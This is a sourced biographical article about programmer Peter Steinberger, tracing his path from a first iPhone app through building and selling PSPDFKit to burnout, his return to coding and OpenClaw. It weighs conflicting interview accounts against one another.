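# Peter Steinberger: from PSPDFKit to OpenClaw and OpenAI

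## Who Peter Steinberger is and how he came to programming

Peter Steinberger (born 1986) is an Austrian programmer and entrepreneur who wrote two very widely used pieces of software. PSPDFKit, which he started around 2010, is a toolkit that other companies build into their apps so that people can read and mark up PDFs. OpenClaw, which he began as a side project in November 2025, is a free AI program that runs on a user's own computer and carries out tasks for them. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Peter Steinberger*, he works there as an engineer on bringing autonomous assistants to a broader audience.

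Developers of iPhone apps had known Steinberger's name for years before most other people learned it through OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "wild" that the project, less than three months after its first commit (a saved change to the code), had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use. Mijares Torres (2026) reported Steinberger's new job under the headline *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, which leaves the last two letters off his surname.

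### Timeline

- 2010: Apple removes his first iPhone app from its store.
- 2010 or 2011: While waiting for an American work visa, he starts selling PSPDFKit.
- 2014: He decides to turn PSPDFKit from a small iPhone product into a larger company.
- 2019: By his own later dating, Steinberger stops being chief executive and turns to research on new products.
- October 2021: PSPDFKit takes its first outside investment, $116 million, and he leaves afterwards.
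- April 2025: He takes up programming again, now with AI tools.
- November 2025: He writes the first version of OpenClaw.
- January 2026: OpenClaw becomes famous and changes its name twice within a week.
- February 2026: He announces that he is joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw will move to a foundation.
- October 2026: He says that he used $10 million worth of AI computing in a month.

### A few terms

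An SDK (software development kit) is ready-made code that other companies build into their own products, and the people who use those products rarely learn its name. Steinberger explained his own SDK, PSPDFKit, with an example in Semaphore's interview *Peter Steinberger, Founder and CEO at PSPDFKit* (2019). When someone taps a file in the Dropbox app, PSPDFKit shows the document and lets them search it or select text. Lufthansa's pilots also had PSPDFKit in the cockpit.

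PSPDFKit was a closed product that customers paid for. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse its code. Its MIT licence is among the most permissive and lets a company sell an altered copy, as long as it keeps the copyright notice.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that reads and writes text, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Providers measure and bill its use in tokens, small units of text such as a short word or a piece of a longer one. They count both the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Asking a chatbot a question costs very little. Steinberger, however, claimed to have spent $10 million on tokens, as Cawley (2026) reported in October 2026 in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. Spread over a month, that would be more than $300,000 a day.

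An LLM on its own only produces text. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that runs the code an LLM writes and sends the result, including any error messages, back to the LLM for correction. The agent repeats this on its own until the code works or someone stops it, and each round uses more tokens. In February 2026 Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for OpenClaw*, that he ran between four and ten agents at once, depending on how much he had slept and how hard the tasks were.

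A personal agent applies the same kind of loop to a person's affairs, acting for them across their messages, files, accounts and devices. OpenClaw is a personal agent that users write to in an ordinary chat app such as WhatsApp. It is not itself an AI model, but needs an LLM, which the user chooses. Press accounts are sometimes unclear about this. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026), a profile in Fortune, calls OpenClaw a "model" in one place and a "website" in another.

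### How the story is known

Steinberger is the main source on his own life, and the account of his early years comes mostly from interviews. He spoke to Semaphore in June 2019, while he was still running PSPDFKit. Two more interviews date from early 2026, when OpenClaw was already famous. He appeared on the software podcast The Pragmatic Engineer in January, in an episode titled *The creator of Clawd*, and spoke with Fridman a few weeks later.

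Accounts of Steinberger's story agree in outline but differ in detail. In 2019 he thought that two people had bought his PDF code in its first week on sale; in 2026 he said three. He told Semaphore that his American visa took nine months, while Roytburg reports six. In the 2019 version, someone at a party in San Francisco introduces him as a pretty good iOS developer (iOS is the iPhone's operating system); in the 2026 version, he is one of the best in Austria. Each difference is minor, and stories do grow over the years, but together they are a reason to prefer the older version where two conflict and not to rely too heavily on round numbers.

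Sources also differ on the founding year of PSPDFKit. Steinberger told Semaphore it was 2010, while his profile on the slide-sharing site Speaker Deck gives 2011. Both are probably fair. He received his American job offer at his first Apple developer conference, and he told Semaphore that he had been attending since 2010. Apple holds the conference in June, so his nine-month wait for the visa would have lasted until the spring of 2011, and the first sales came during that wait. Rhyne also writes, in *Swift by Sundell Podcast with Peter Steinberger*, a 2018 post on the company's blog, that the product started as a one-off job for a client while Steinberger waited for his visa.

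It is less clear how long he stayed at the company. In both 2026 interviews he says thirteen years, which would take him to 2023 or 2024, and Roytburg also puts his exit in 2023. But the investment came in 2021, and on his website he writes that he stopped being chief executive in 2019. He may be counting years when he still had some part in the business, or he may be repeating an inexact figure out of habit.

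The interview transcripts also contain errors. In the software-generated transcript of the Pragmatic Engineer episode, the first iPhone is unavailable in "Australia", presumably a mistake for Austria. Semaphore's text mentions an "iPod" in the Lufthansa cockpit, presumably an iPad. A human transcriber worked on Fridman's, but it still comes with a warning about errors. These mistakes are easy to spot, but a small misplaced word can change the order of events, as in one case discussed below.

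### Childhood, studies and a first app

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria and describes himself as an introvert. When he was about fourteen, one of his family's summer guests, a computer enthusiast, brought a computer with him. Steinberger was fascinated and begged his mother to buy him one.

The earliest project he recalls in the Pragmatic Engineer episode was a small, dishonest business. He took an old DOS game from his school and wrote copy protection for the floppy disk so that he could sell it. The game then took about two minutes to load. After that he wrote small Windows scripts and made websites with some JavaScript, though he says he had no idea what he was doing. He didn't have to learn a programming language properly until university.

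Steinberger attended the Vienna University of Technology, where, according to Roytburg, he studied software engineering. His family had little money and he had to pay for his studies himself, so he worked full-time at a company in Vienna while other students were on holiday. The job was supposed to last one month, between his military service and the start of his course, but it turned into six months, and he ended up staying for about five years.

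On his first day there, someone handed him a thick book on MFC, an older Microsoft library for writing Windows programs. He found it terrible, so he used .NET, a newer Microsoft system, and told nobody for months, by which time it was too late to go back. The finished program took a very long time to start. He says he did this sort of thing more than once, and that the company kept him because his code worked.

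A friend at university showed Steinberger an iPhone. He held it for about a minute and bought his own straight away, but didn't yet think of writing apps for it. Around 2009, he typed a long message on the website of the dating service Gayromeo while riding the subway, and pressed send just as the train went into a tunnel. An error message came up, the page had already disabled its send button, and he couldn't save the text because the iPhone didn't yet have copy and paste. He went home furious and downloaded Xcode, the program developers use to write apps for Apple's devices.

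He built an unofficial client, an app that gives access to someone else's service without that company's involvement. It had to get its data from Gayromeo's ordinary web pages, so it downloaded them as a browser would and picked out the parts it needed with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Programmers generally advise against this, as he says himself, because a small change to the page can break the patterns. He also used test versions of Apple's software and a modified compiler (the program that turns source code into something a phone can run), because he wanted features that were not officially available yet. It took him quite a while to get anything running. He wrote to the company about his app, heard nothing, and put it in the App Store anyway. The two sides must have come to terms at some point, because an old page of Steinberger's website lists ROMEO BV, the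 firm behind the dating service, under his previous work.

In the podcast he says that the app cost "five bucks" and made "like ten K" in its first months, without naming a currency. Schulz calls it a five-euro app in *Gays made to feel uncomfortable*, a German report from the time, so the earnings were most likely in euros too, though only Steinberger gives a figure for them. Earnings of €10,000 are plausible, since Apple kept 30 per cent of each sale and he would have needed to sell roughly 3,000 copies over those months. He had entered his grandfather's bank account because Apple's forms confused him, and his grandfather rang him to report a strange, large payment from Apple.

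With money coming in, he told his employer he was leaving to work on the app. His boss mocked him and called apps a fad. Steinberger says he resolved then to own a company worth more than his boss's, and that it took him eight years.

Apple soon removed the app. Steinberger was at a party at three in the morning when a man from Apple called to tell him that people had reported pictures in it. Schulz independently confirms the main points. He names Steinberger as the developer of the app, "Mobile Romeo", and writes that Apple removed it on a Friday after users complained of "inappropriate images". Paying members of the dating service could see pornographic pictures through the app, but only after logging in to their own accounts. Apple had checked the app before allowing it into the store. The report is undated, but Schulz mentions that Apple had deleted thousands of apps that February for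 being too revealing, which places it in 2010. He also writes, as Steinberger does not, that Apple only stopped sales of the app and that people who already had it could keep using it.

Steinberger probably said, or meant, that he had only just quit his job when the phone call came. The transcript has "I just quit my job" directly after the call, as if the call had made him resign, but he has already described the scene with his boss by then. That timing makes the call much worse for him, because he had given up a steady job for a product that depended entirely on another company's permission, which he no longer had.

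He went freelance. Before PSPDFKit, he also taught iOS and Mac programming at his old university, according to his Speaker Deck profile. He then attended his first Apple developer conference, in San Francisco, and went to a party where somebody introduced him as a good iOS developer. People he met there told him to drop by their office the next day. The visit turned into eight hours of interviews and ended in a job offer from a popular startup, he told Semaphore. The startup was probably Scribd, a San Francisco document-sharing site that he lists among his previous work. He accepted without much thought and expected the visa to take two or three months. Since he might have to move any day, he stopped taking on long projects, so he had time to spare when a friend asked for a PDF display engine that Steinberger had written for a client.

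## PSPDFKit: from a reused piece of code to a company

The client had wanted a magazine app. Apple launched the iPad in 2010, and publishers hoped it would save the magazine business. At a Nokia event for developers, someone told Steinberger about an app that a team in Eastern Europe had built. It worked but sometimes crashed, and fixing it sounded like an interesting short job. In his Pragmatic Engineer interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he calls the app's code the worst he had ever seen. It was all in one file, with thousands of lines of Objective-C, then the main language for Apple apps, and whenever he fixed one thing something else broke. He got the app more or less stable, then told the client he would rewrite the whole thing in a month, but the rewrite took two.

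The rewrite left him with a PDF viewer. He says he had spent far too long on details such as how a page moved when the reader turned the device. Then a friend wrote that he was also working on a magazine app and finding it really hard. Steinberger cut the PDF part out of his own app, checked that the client didn't mind, and sold it to the friend. The sale suggested that others might need it too.

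Steinberger put up a website in an afternoon by stripping down a WordPress template to run on GitHub's web hosting. He chose a payment processor by asking on Twitter. Buyers received a link to a zip file of source code in his personal Dropbox. He announced the product in a tweet, and by his 2026 account, three people paid about $200 each that week, while ten more complained about missing features. He started adding them, including text selection, which he expected to be fairly easy and found over three months that it wasn't. He raised the price as the product grew, and that summer, while lying by a lake, he received emails about sales at $600 and $800.

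In *Moving On*, a blog post from spring 2012, Steinberger writes that friends had partly inspired him and that he had wanted to try selling components, so the business was not simply an accident. Others were already selling them, including the Drobnik company, which ran a "parts store" for iOS code. In Cocoanetics' *Commercial Development License* (2012), the company published a licence adapted from Steinberger's. His was stricter, allowing a customer to use PSPDFKit in only one app, while Drobnik's customers could use a component in every app they published under their own account.

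### The visa and the San Francisco job

*Moving On* also clears up most of the confusion over dates, since Steinberger wrote it within a year of the events. He dates the party where he got his job offer to Apple's 2011 conference, says the visa took "more than six months", and gives 13 April 2012 as the day he would be independent again. The Semaphore interview, seven years later, points to 2010 for the party and a nine-month wait for the visa.

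The 2012 version is more consistent. If he waited a little over six months from June 2011, he arrived in San Francisco around the new year. He worked there for about three months before his manager stepped in, which would have been in late March or April 2012. A nine-month wait would have delayed his arrival until March, too late for three months' work before his flight home, so Roytburg's figure of six months is closer.

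By this dating, the first sales were in the summer of 2011, so 2011 is the better founding year for the business. The earlier date may refer to the client's app. According to Craft Conf's programme for one of his later talks, Steinberger had been building PSPDFKit since 2010 and founded the company, PSPDFKit GmbH, in 2011, but his biography in the same programme dates the original code to 2011.

He also finished his bachelor's degree during the wait. He told Semaphore that by the time he left for San Francisco, PSPDFKit was earning almost as much as the new job paid. In 2026, he said it was already earning more. In *Moving On*, written at the end of his stay, he says only that it "now" earns more. No figures are available for either income. As a rough guide, matching a $100,000 salary would take 125 sales a year at $800 each, or between two and three a week.

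He went anyway, partly for the experience. Some of the well-known iOS developers he had hoped to work with had already left. He worked at the startup by day and on PSPDFKit at night and at weekends, and at one point had to use his own framework to build something for his employer. When his manager, Sabine, noticed that he looked unwell and asked if he was all right, he told her everything. The company gave him a week to choose between the job and the product.

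Steinberger also faced a second deadline. Once he gave up the job, his visa allowed him only about a week to leave the country. The two deadlines are treated as one in the 2026 interview. He tried to sell his bed, couch and television and moved back to Austria. In both later interviews he describes the decision as easy. In 2012 he wrote that it wasn't hard, but corrected himself in the next sentence, saying it had been very hard because he hated letting people down.

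NSConference, a developers' conference, gave him what he calls the final kick. He spoke there in 2012 about selling iOS frameworks. The slides, which Steinberger (2013) published as *Being the Middleman*, include the output of his release script. With one command, the script compiled the product, generated its documentation, updated the demo on GitHub and copied version 1.9.7 to a backup folder in Dropbox. Automating these steps made sense because he had been running the business after work.

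### What makes PDF hard

People use PDFs because they look the same everywhere. If a contract refers to a clause on page seven, that clause will be on page seven on every device. Word files and web pages can't guarantee this. A PDF does it by recording where each mark goes on the page, but it doesn't have to record what the marks mean.

Text is the clearest example. A PDF draws letters as shapes from a font, and the file can number those shapes in any order. Suppose a document begins with the name "Anna" and numbers each shape as it first appears. The name becomes 1, 2, 2, 3. It looks right on screen, but a search for "Anna" finds nothing unless the software can translate the numbers back into letters. Some files have a table for this, some have a faulty one and some have none. Few programs used Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, when PDF appeared in 1993. Steinberger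 told Semaphore that PDF is the older of the two, but Unicode first appeared in 1991.

Selecting text is harder still, because a PDF doesn't have to store its words in reading order. When a reader drags a finger across a two-column page, the software has to work out from the positions of the letters which ones belong together.

Displaying PDFs also took a lot of memory. A page is a set of drawing instructions that the device has to turn into a picture, and Steinberger recalls that this could take 30 MB when "the whole system had 64 megabytes". His 64 MB is probably what was available to an app, since the first iPad had 256 MB altogether. A reader who swipes expects the next page at once, so a good app prepares it in advance. Two pages at 30 MB each would leave 4 MB for everything else, and iOS shuts down apps that use too much. The finished picture takes far less memory than drawing it, about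 3 MB for a full screen on that iPad (1,024 by 768 pixels at four bytes per pixel), so it makes sense to draw a page once and keep the picture. PSPDFKit advertised this kind of caching on its early GitHub page and let developers decide how much to store.

Many PDFs are also broken, because the programs that write them don't always follow the specification, which runs to about a thousand pages. Adobe's Acrobat opens many of these faulty files anyway, and customers expected PSPDFKit to do the same. Steinberger told Semaphore that people don't care whether a PDF is broken, because they probably got it from somebody else and just want to read it. His engineers had to find out what Acrobat did with a damaged file and imitate it. Repairing files could also cause problems. PSPDFKit once opened a badly damaged document, fixed perhaps eight faults out of ten and saved it. Other PDF readers had accepted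 the original but rejected the saved version, and customers blamed PSPDFKit for breaking it.

In the 2026 interview, Steinberger described a customer's 50,000-page file that took four minutes to load. It appears in the transcript as a "text bible from Canada", possibly a mishearing of "tax bible". He had assumed that a document might contain 100 or perhaps 400 links, like those in a table of contents, and his software read all of them when it opened a file. This one had more than 100 on every page.

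The host, Gergely Orosz, put the total at 500,000 links, but 50,000 times 100 is five million. Steinberger says his assumptions were wrong by a factor of 1,000, but five million links is 12,500 times as many as 400. If the whole four minutes went on links, the software was reading about 21,000 of them per second. At that rate, a document with 400 links would have taken a fiftieth of a second, too short a delay for anyone testing ordinary files to notice.

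The solution was to read a page's links only when someone needed them, which programmers call lazy loading. In an app of his own, Steinberger could have just changed the code, but customers had written programs that assumed the links were already there, and those programs had to keep working. He spent about two months redesigning PSPDFKit's internals without changing how customers' programs used it.

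PDFs can contain small programs in JavaScript, the language of web pages. Government forms use them to check what people type in. To show that its software could run these programs, the company made a PDF that looked and worked like the iPhone's calculator. Apple's Preview displayed the calculator, but pressing the buttons did nothing. PSPDFKit ran the programs by default, and customers with stricter security needs could switch them off.

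Steinberger sorts software problems by whether they are easy or hard and whether they are interesting or dull. Developers will happily build something interesting themselves, and they don't need to buy something easy. PDF was good for business because it was hard and hardly anybody wanted to work on it.

### Selling to developers

Apple already offered a free way to show a PDF in an app. PSPDFKit's early GitHub page recommended it to anyone who needed only a quick solution, and PSPDFKit to those who wanted speed, search, thumbnails and more control. Steinberger says he wanted PSPDFKit to feel as if Apple had made it. He says some competitors had been around longer and had many more features, but developers who tried several products liked his best. This is the founder's own account, though a developer quoted on the GitHub page also called PSPDFKit the "closest thing to iBooks so far", referring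 to Apple's reading app.

Steinberger aimed his marketing at programmers, although their managers signed the contracts. If the programmers liked the product, they would argue for it inside their companies. Instead of sending cold emails, PSPDFKit's staff spoke at conferences and wrote technical articles about problems they had solved. Colleagues sometimes worried about giving away secrets, but Steinberger says he mostly ignored them.

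Steinberger says he made everyone at the company spend one full day a month writing a blog post. In Nutrient's *2016 In Review* (PSPDFKit later took the name Nutrient), he and two colleagues describe a more modest target of one good post a week. The company had between 22 and 31 employees that year, so a monthly post from each would have made five to seven a week. Either the rule was looser than he remembers, or it came later, or many drafts went unpublished.

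Support was the other part of the sales method. Steinberger answered many requests himself, starting with the newest. He argues that a reply within five minutes seems magical, while a customer who has already waited a day will hardly notice a second day. This is a clever way to impress people, but it makes those who have waited longest wait even longer. Later, all engineers took weekly turns on support and wrote the documentation for their own features. If other programmers kept misunderstanding a function, its designer would hear about it directly.

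PSPDFKit dropped the fixed price of its early days. Companies that wanted the product had to contact the sales team, which estimated what they would be willing to pay. Steinberger describes the method as "we're going to look at your company and then just take the dice". He admits that this sounds horrible but thinks it is the fairest way to price such a product. A freelancer and a Fortune 500 company get very different value from the same code, and a single price would exclude one of them. A low price can even deter a large company, which won't start its purchasing process for $500.

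His argument supports charging customers different prices, but it is a weaker defence of keeping those prices secret, since a public list could also have separate prices for freelancers and large companies. Secrecy benefits the seller, who can adjust the price to each buyer. Some of the early structure survived. According to Nutrient's *Licensing* page, customers still paid for each app separately and chose from a list of components, each with its own features.

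### The turn of 2014

For its first few years PSPDFKit was Steinberger and some freelancers, and he says he hired far too late. Around 2014 he had to decide whether to keep it that small. He liked coding and would have been content with a small iOS product, but Android was growing quickly, and he believed that a company selling only to iPhone developers would slowly become irrelevant.

Steinberger chose to expand and brought in people for the parts of the business he knew less about. The most important was Jonathan Rhyne, who had worked at an American law firm advising mobile software companies. Rhyne is titled co-founder, although he joined in 2014, three years after the founding. The PDF Association's *Jonathan Rhyne* profile lists his duties as chief operating officer: project management, sales, marketing, hiring, finance and legal affairs. On the startup site Wellfound, he is the "business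 guy" who oversaw growth from three people to more than 25.

Martin Schürrer's role is less clear. The law firm DORDA, which advised the shareholders on the 2021 investment, names him as a co-founder alongside Steinberger and Rhyne, and he signed the 2016 review with them. On Wellfound he mentions an interest in Elixir, a programming language mostly used for servers. Steinberger told Semaphore that in 2014 he also needed help with the backend, the part of a system that runs on servers, so Schürrer probably handled that work.

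Rhyne pressed the company to switch to subscriptions. Customers had been buying a version of PSPDFKit with some months of updates, which raised awkward questions, such as what to do when someone reported a bug just after their support ran out. It also made monthly income unpredictable, so Steinberger found it hard to hire people. He was sceptical of subscriptions but agreed, and says there was almost no protest. Business customers liked knowing their costs in advance, and they needed updates anyway, because a new version of iOS could stop an old version of PSPDFKit from working.

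Regular income was even more important because new sales were slow. A company might try PSPDFKit for six months, spend another three on the contract and take up to six more to pay, which could mean 15 months in all. PSPDFKit had no outside investors, so it had to pay its staff from earlier sales while it waited. Renewals brought in money without this delay. Semaphore's interviewer pointed out that customers also had good reason to renew, since replacing an SDK means removing it from an app and building in another. By 2019 Steinberger no longer considered the long wait a problem.

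Other records from the time support his dates for the expansion. According to a 2016 discussion on Product Hunt's *PDF Viewer* page, the company had been working on Android for almost two years. It released a browser version in December 2016, a year after starting work on it. Instant, a service that lets several people mark up the same document at once, took more than two years to reach a public test version.

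To avoid writing everything several times, the programmers put the PDF handling into a common core of about 500,000 lines of C++, a language that runs on almost any system. They wrote the buttons and menus separately for each platform because, according to the same discussion, sharing them meant compromises. The core also replaced the older code that turned pages into images, which Steinberger still calls buggy. According to Nutrient's history page, *PSPDFKit*, the company's software uses a modified version of PDFium, the open-source PDF library in Google's Chrome browser. It isn't clear whether the 500,000 lines include PDFium.

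In October 2016 the company released its own app, PDF Viewer, which Apple featured in the App Store. By then PSPDFKit's customers included Dropbox, Evernote, Box, IBM and United Airlines, according to its *PDF Viewer* announcement. Customers of this size explain the user numbers in descriptions of PSPDFKit. Wellfound puts the number at half a billion people, and Steinberger later spoke of a billion devices. Both figures must come mostly from people who had installed a customer's app, some of whom may never have opened a PDF in it.

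### A company without an office

Steinberger says he knew from the start that he wouldn't find everyone he needed in Vienna. Nutrient's *How PSPDFKit Succeeds at Being a Remote Company* describes the firm as remote for its entire existence, but Steinberger remembers it starting that way and ending up with a mix of office and remote work, which he says made things more complicated.

Staff used the chat program Slack as their main office. Announcements had their own channel, so staff could use the weekly meeting to show one another what they were proud of, such as a new feature or a bug that had been hard to find. They also met in person, once in a 700-year-old Catalan castle. Nutrient's *2019 in review* (2019) mentions two such gatherings that year, in Barcelona and Vienna.

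Hiring was slow and cautious. Everyone who interviewed a candidate could object, and according to Nutrient's *Hiring a distributed team*, one objection was usually enough to reject the candidate. This protects a small team from bad hires, but the company must also have lost some unusual candidates because one person disliked them.

The programmers were just as careful with the product's API, the set of commands through which a customer's app controls PSPDFKit. Steinberger (2019) explained in *How We Work at PSPDFKit* that thousands of apps relied on those commands, so ideally they should never change. Before adding a feature, an engineer wrote a proposal covering its reasons, drawbacks, alternatives and new commands on every platform. Colleagues reviewed new commands before release. The trouble with the 50,000-page file shows why this care was needed, since an early assumption could lead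 to months of work once customers had built on it.

The company grew from 22 people to 31 during 2016. Rhyne put the number at 40 in July 2018, and Steinberger gave Semaphore the same figure in June 2019. Both probably rounded, but growth seems to have slowed for a while. The company was still small for the amount of software it maintained. In 2016, six people worked on the Android version and released 37 updates.

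### The benchmark that browser makers used

The first browser version of PSPDFKit needed a server to draw the pages. A few months later the company released a version that did everything in the browser using WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers quickly run code from languages such as C++. This saved the engineers from rewriting half a million lines in JavaScript. But users first had to wait while the browser translated all that code for their computers.

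In 2018 the company published a benchmark, a standard test that anyone could use to see how well a browser ran PSPDFKit. It timed start-up and ordinary tasks. The tasks listed on PSPDFKit's *WebAssembly Benchmark* page include drawing every page, searching for text and exporting the document. Nutrient's *A real-world WebAssembly benchmark* reports scores on a Mac of 1,902 for Firefox, 5,408 for Chrome and 8,382 for Safari, where lower is better. The engineers had also made a plain JavaScript version for older browsers, and they were surprised that it beat the WebAssembly version in every browser except Firefox.

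They showed the results to Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple. Steinberger later boasted that he had "all these companies working really hard on making my renderer faster". In Google's case, there is good evidence from outside PSPDFKit. The team behind V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, was building a new compiler that would produce working code quickly and leave optimisation until later. In V8's *Liftoff*, the team reports testing it on PSPDFKit, two game demos and an Autodesk program. Start-up improved significantly. The quickly produced code ran 18 to 54 per cent slower than fully optimised code, but V8 would gradually replace it in normal use.

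In June 2018 an Apple engineer changed Safari so that it no longer recorded a diagnostic signal each time a page called WebAssembly code, which could happen hundreds of thousands of times a second. Barati (2018), in *Changeset 233378*, reports that the change made "a soon to be released Wasm benchmark" run about four times faster. He doesn't name the benchmark, but the bug number, 187196, is the one PSPDFKit's engineers give in their post.

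The claim that Microsoft's engineers optimised for the test comes only from PSPDFKit's post. Microsoft's Edge browser improved from 11,751 to 5,207 on Windows. The browser makers were improving WebAssembly for everyone, and Google had other test programs, but a PDF company with about 40 employees had got at least two of them to measure their work against its product.

Steinberger was probably not the main person behind it. He says the web was the area he looked into least, because he had someone very good in charge of it. The names on the benchmark post are Giuseppe Gurgone and Philipp Spiess.

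## The 2021 investment, his departure and the years away

By 2021 PSPDFKit had grown to about 70 people, by Steinberger's later count, and had funded itself entirely from sales. On 30 September that year, PSPDFKit (2021) announced its first outside investment, of more than €100 million (about $116 million at the time). Insight Partners, a New York firm that specialises in growing software companies, led the investment. Insight Partners (2021) dated the same announcement 1 October, so later accounts place the deal in either September or October.

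The blog post *PSPDFKit Takes Venture Capital* (2021) quotes the journalist Ingrid Lunden, who reported that PSPDFKit had been profitable for a while and wanted to grow faster. It planned to buy other businesses and, for the first time, make a serious effort at sales and marketing.

Ryan Hinkle, a managing director at Insight, was to join the board, and Rhyne stayed on as chief executive. Steinberger and Schürrer gave up their full-time roles, though according to the announcement they remained "significantly invested". Steinberger wrote at the time that he was moving into an advisory role.

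### Investment or sale?

Insight's deal seems to have combined an investment, in which the company issues new shares and receives the money, with a sale, in which existing owners are paid for their shares. The plan to fund acquisitions suggests that some of the money went to the company. DORDA, the founders' law firm, also refers to three sellers and a purchase price, which the parties agreed to keep secret. All three founders kept some of their shares, so they still had a stake in the company.

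Insight took control of PSPDFKit. According to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's merger notice, *Insight Holdings Group, LLC; PSPDFKit GmbH* (2021), Insight intended to acquire most of the shares and "sole control", which would let it decide the company's strategy without the other shareholders' agreement. The authority received the notification on 27 August, about five weeks before the deal became public, and raised no objection. It is therefore fair to say either that PSPDFKit took an investment or that its founders sold it.

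The headline figure gives little indication of what the founders earned, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the company was worth €120 million before the deal. Insight pays the founders €70 million for existing shares and pays the company €30 million for new ones. The new cash raises the company's value to €150 million, with Insight owning two thirds and the founders one third. The announced investment would be €100 million, but the founders would have received €70 million between them, before tax.

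Neither the split between the company and its founders nor the split among the three founders is public, so nobody outside the deal can say how much Steinberger received. Roytburg's phrase "€100 million exit" could easily suggest that he received the whole sum, which is very unlikely. If about €100 million bought more than half of the shares but not all of them, PSPDFKit was worth roughly between €100 million and €200 million.

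Steinberger says he has enough money never to work again. He also told Fridman that he had donated quite a lot and had a foundation for people who "weren't so lucky". This foundation is separate from the later OpenClaw Foundation.

### When he left

The documents date Steinberger's exit to the end of 2021. The company and DORDA expected the deal to close in the last three months of that year. The company made its first acquisition on 25 January 2022, according to DCP's *PSPDFKit Acquires Leading Document Software Provider Muhimbi* (2022).

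Steinberger had already stopped being chief executive in 2019, according to the old page of his website. He still held the post when Semaphore interviewed him that June, so the change probably came in the second half of the year. He told Fridman that he had spent about two years making himself obsolete when Insight's offer arrived, which fits the gap between 2019 and 2021.

The "10 years" in his 2021 post also fits, counting from 2011, but the "13 years" he mentions now does not. Thirteen years before the end of 2021 was 2008, when the iPad didn't exist and he hadn't yet written his first app. Counting 13 years from 2011 doesn't work either, because he would have stayed until 2024, and in February of that year he gave a talk about life after the sale. An attendee wrote that the last two years had been the hardest of Steinberger's life, in a description that accompanies the slides, *What Nobody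 Tells You When Selling Your Business* (Steinberger, 2024). Those two years would have begun in early 2022.

Roytburg's date of 2023 has the same problem. Steinberger says he returned to programming in April 2025 after more than three years away. If he had left in 2023, the break could have lasted at most two years and four months.

The 13-year figure may come from adding the break to the time at the company. In *A New Beginning*, a 2025 blog post, Steinberger writes of "a decade" in iOS and similar development and of three years since the sale. In *Finding My Spark Again*, from the same year, he says he spent "over 13 years" building the company. He may have counted from the founding to the time of writing. This is a guess, but it would explain how the longer figure got into the 2026 interviews.

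### Burnout

Steinberger wanted to make himself obsolete partly because he enjoyed the job less as the company grew. In Metacast's transcript of the Pragmatic Engineer interview, he says that he worked most weekends, that there were more rules and more quarrels, and that looking after the product became more like gardening. He had never particularly wanted to be chief executive, and he calls the post a "waste bin" because it gets every problem that other people can't solve or have made worse. He also found it lonely because he felt he couldn't be negative in front of the staff, even when something really bad had happened.

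Steinberger's co-founder called him at five one weekend morning to say that a big airline's planes couldn't fly, apparently because PSPDFKit was crashing. Many airlines have replaced pilots' paper documents with tablets, so a broken document app can keep a plane on the ground. Steinberger examined the airline's app with a disassembler, a tool that turns a finished program back into instructions a programmer can read. He says he proved that the airline had made PSPDFKit crash by tampering with its code.

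The problem involved the licence key, a code that shows a customer has paid to use the SDK in a particular app. In Metacast's transcript, the airline's changes triggered the software's fallback behaviour for a missing or wrong key, while in the one by Versolexis they were meant to bypass it. Steinberger blames the customer in both versions, but if he is right, a mechanism that protected PSPDFKit's income also helped ground an airline's planes. Until he had his proof, he thought a lawsuit would destroy PSPDFKit. He names neither the airline nor the year, which makes the story hard to check.

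He told Fridman that he burned out from "mostly people stuff", including disputes with his co-founders. He said the managers fought a lot, and he now thinks he was wrong to believe he had to lead the company democratically. This is only his side, and the 2021 announcement doesn't help in judging it because it only praises the founders. But he gave a similar account before OpenClaw made him famous. The description of his 2024 talk mentions conflicts, burnout and a feeling of losing control as more people joined.

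In both 2026 interviews, Steinberger plays down overwork as a cause of burnout and says it comes more from conflict or from working on something you no longer believe in. He gives the hours more weight in *Finding My Spark Again*, where he describes putting "200%" of his time and energy into the company while his friends had fun every weekend. His later view has some support, since in January 2026 he was again working very long hours and not sleeping enough, this time on OpenClaw, and was enjoying himself enormously.

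### Three years without a plan

Steinberger told Fridman that once he was free to leave, he sat in front of the screen, felt empty and "couldn't get code out anymore". He compared himself to Austin Powers, the film spy whose enemies steal his "mojo". He stopped trying and booked a one-way trip to Madrid.

He felt he had missed out on life and tried to catch up. *Finding My Spark Again* mentions hard partying, plenty of therapy, a move to another country and ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink from the Amazon. The mention of partying also confirms Metacast's transcript of the Pragmatic Engineer interview, which has him saying "I party a lot", over Versolexis's, which has "I slept a lot".

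He was about 35, with no need to earn money and nothing in particular to do. He says retiring so early messed with his mind, and he remembers these as hard years. He now advises people not to work hard just so they can retire. He told Fridman that someone who wakes up with nothing to look forward to soon gets bored and may look for stimulation in drugs, which get boring too. He gave this as general advice and didn't say how much of it applied to him.

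The references in his 2024 talk at an iOS conference in Singapore give some idea of what he was reading. They include Eckhart Tolle's *The Power of Now*, research on gratitude, an app for reducing screen time and a life-coaching website. He also cites two studies of money and happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that everyday mood stopped improving with income above about $75,000 a year, while a later study, from 2021, found that it kept improving above that level. Steinberger said in 2026 that money solves many problems but matters less the more you have, because "a cheeseburger is a cheeseburger".

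Fridman exaggerates slightly when he introduces Steinberger as having "vanished for three years". Steinberger's blog did go quiet, and there were months when he never turned on his computer. But more than a year before his return, he spoke to a room full of iPhone developers. His slides had illustrations from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, so he hadn't missed the rise of AI altogether.

Steinberger had heard that founders often take a year off after leaving their companies. He thinks he needed longer because he had been at his for so long. In 2025 he concluded that nobody finds a purpose by moving to another country and that you have to create one. By then he had gone back to an old side project and was programming again.

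### The company after him

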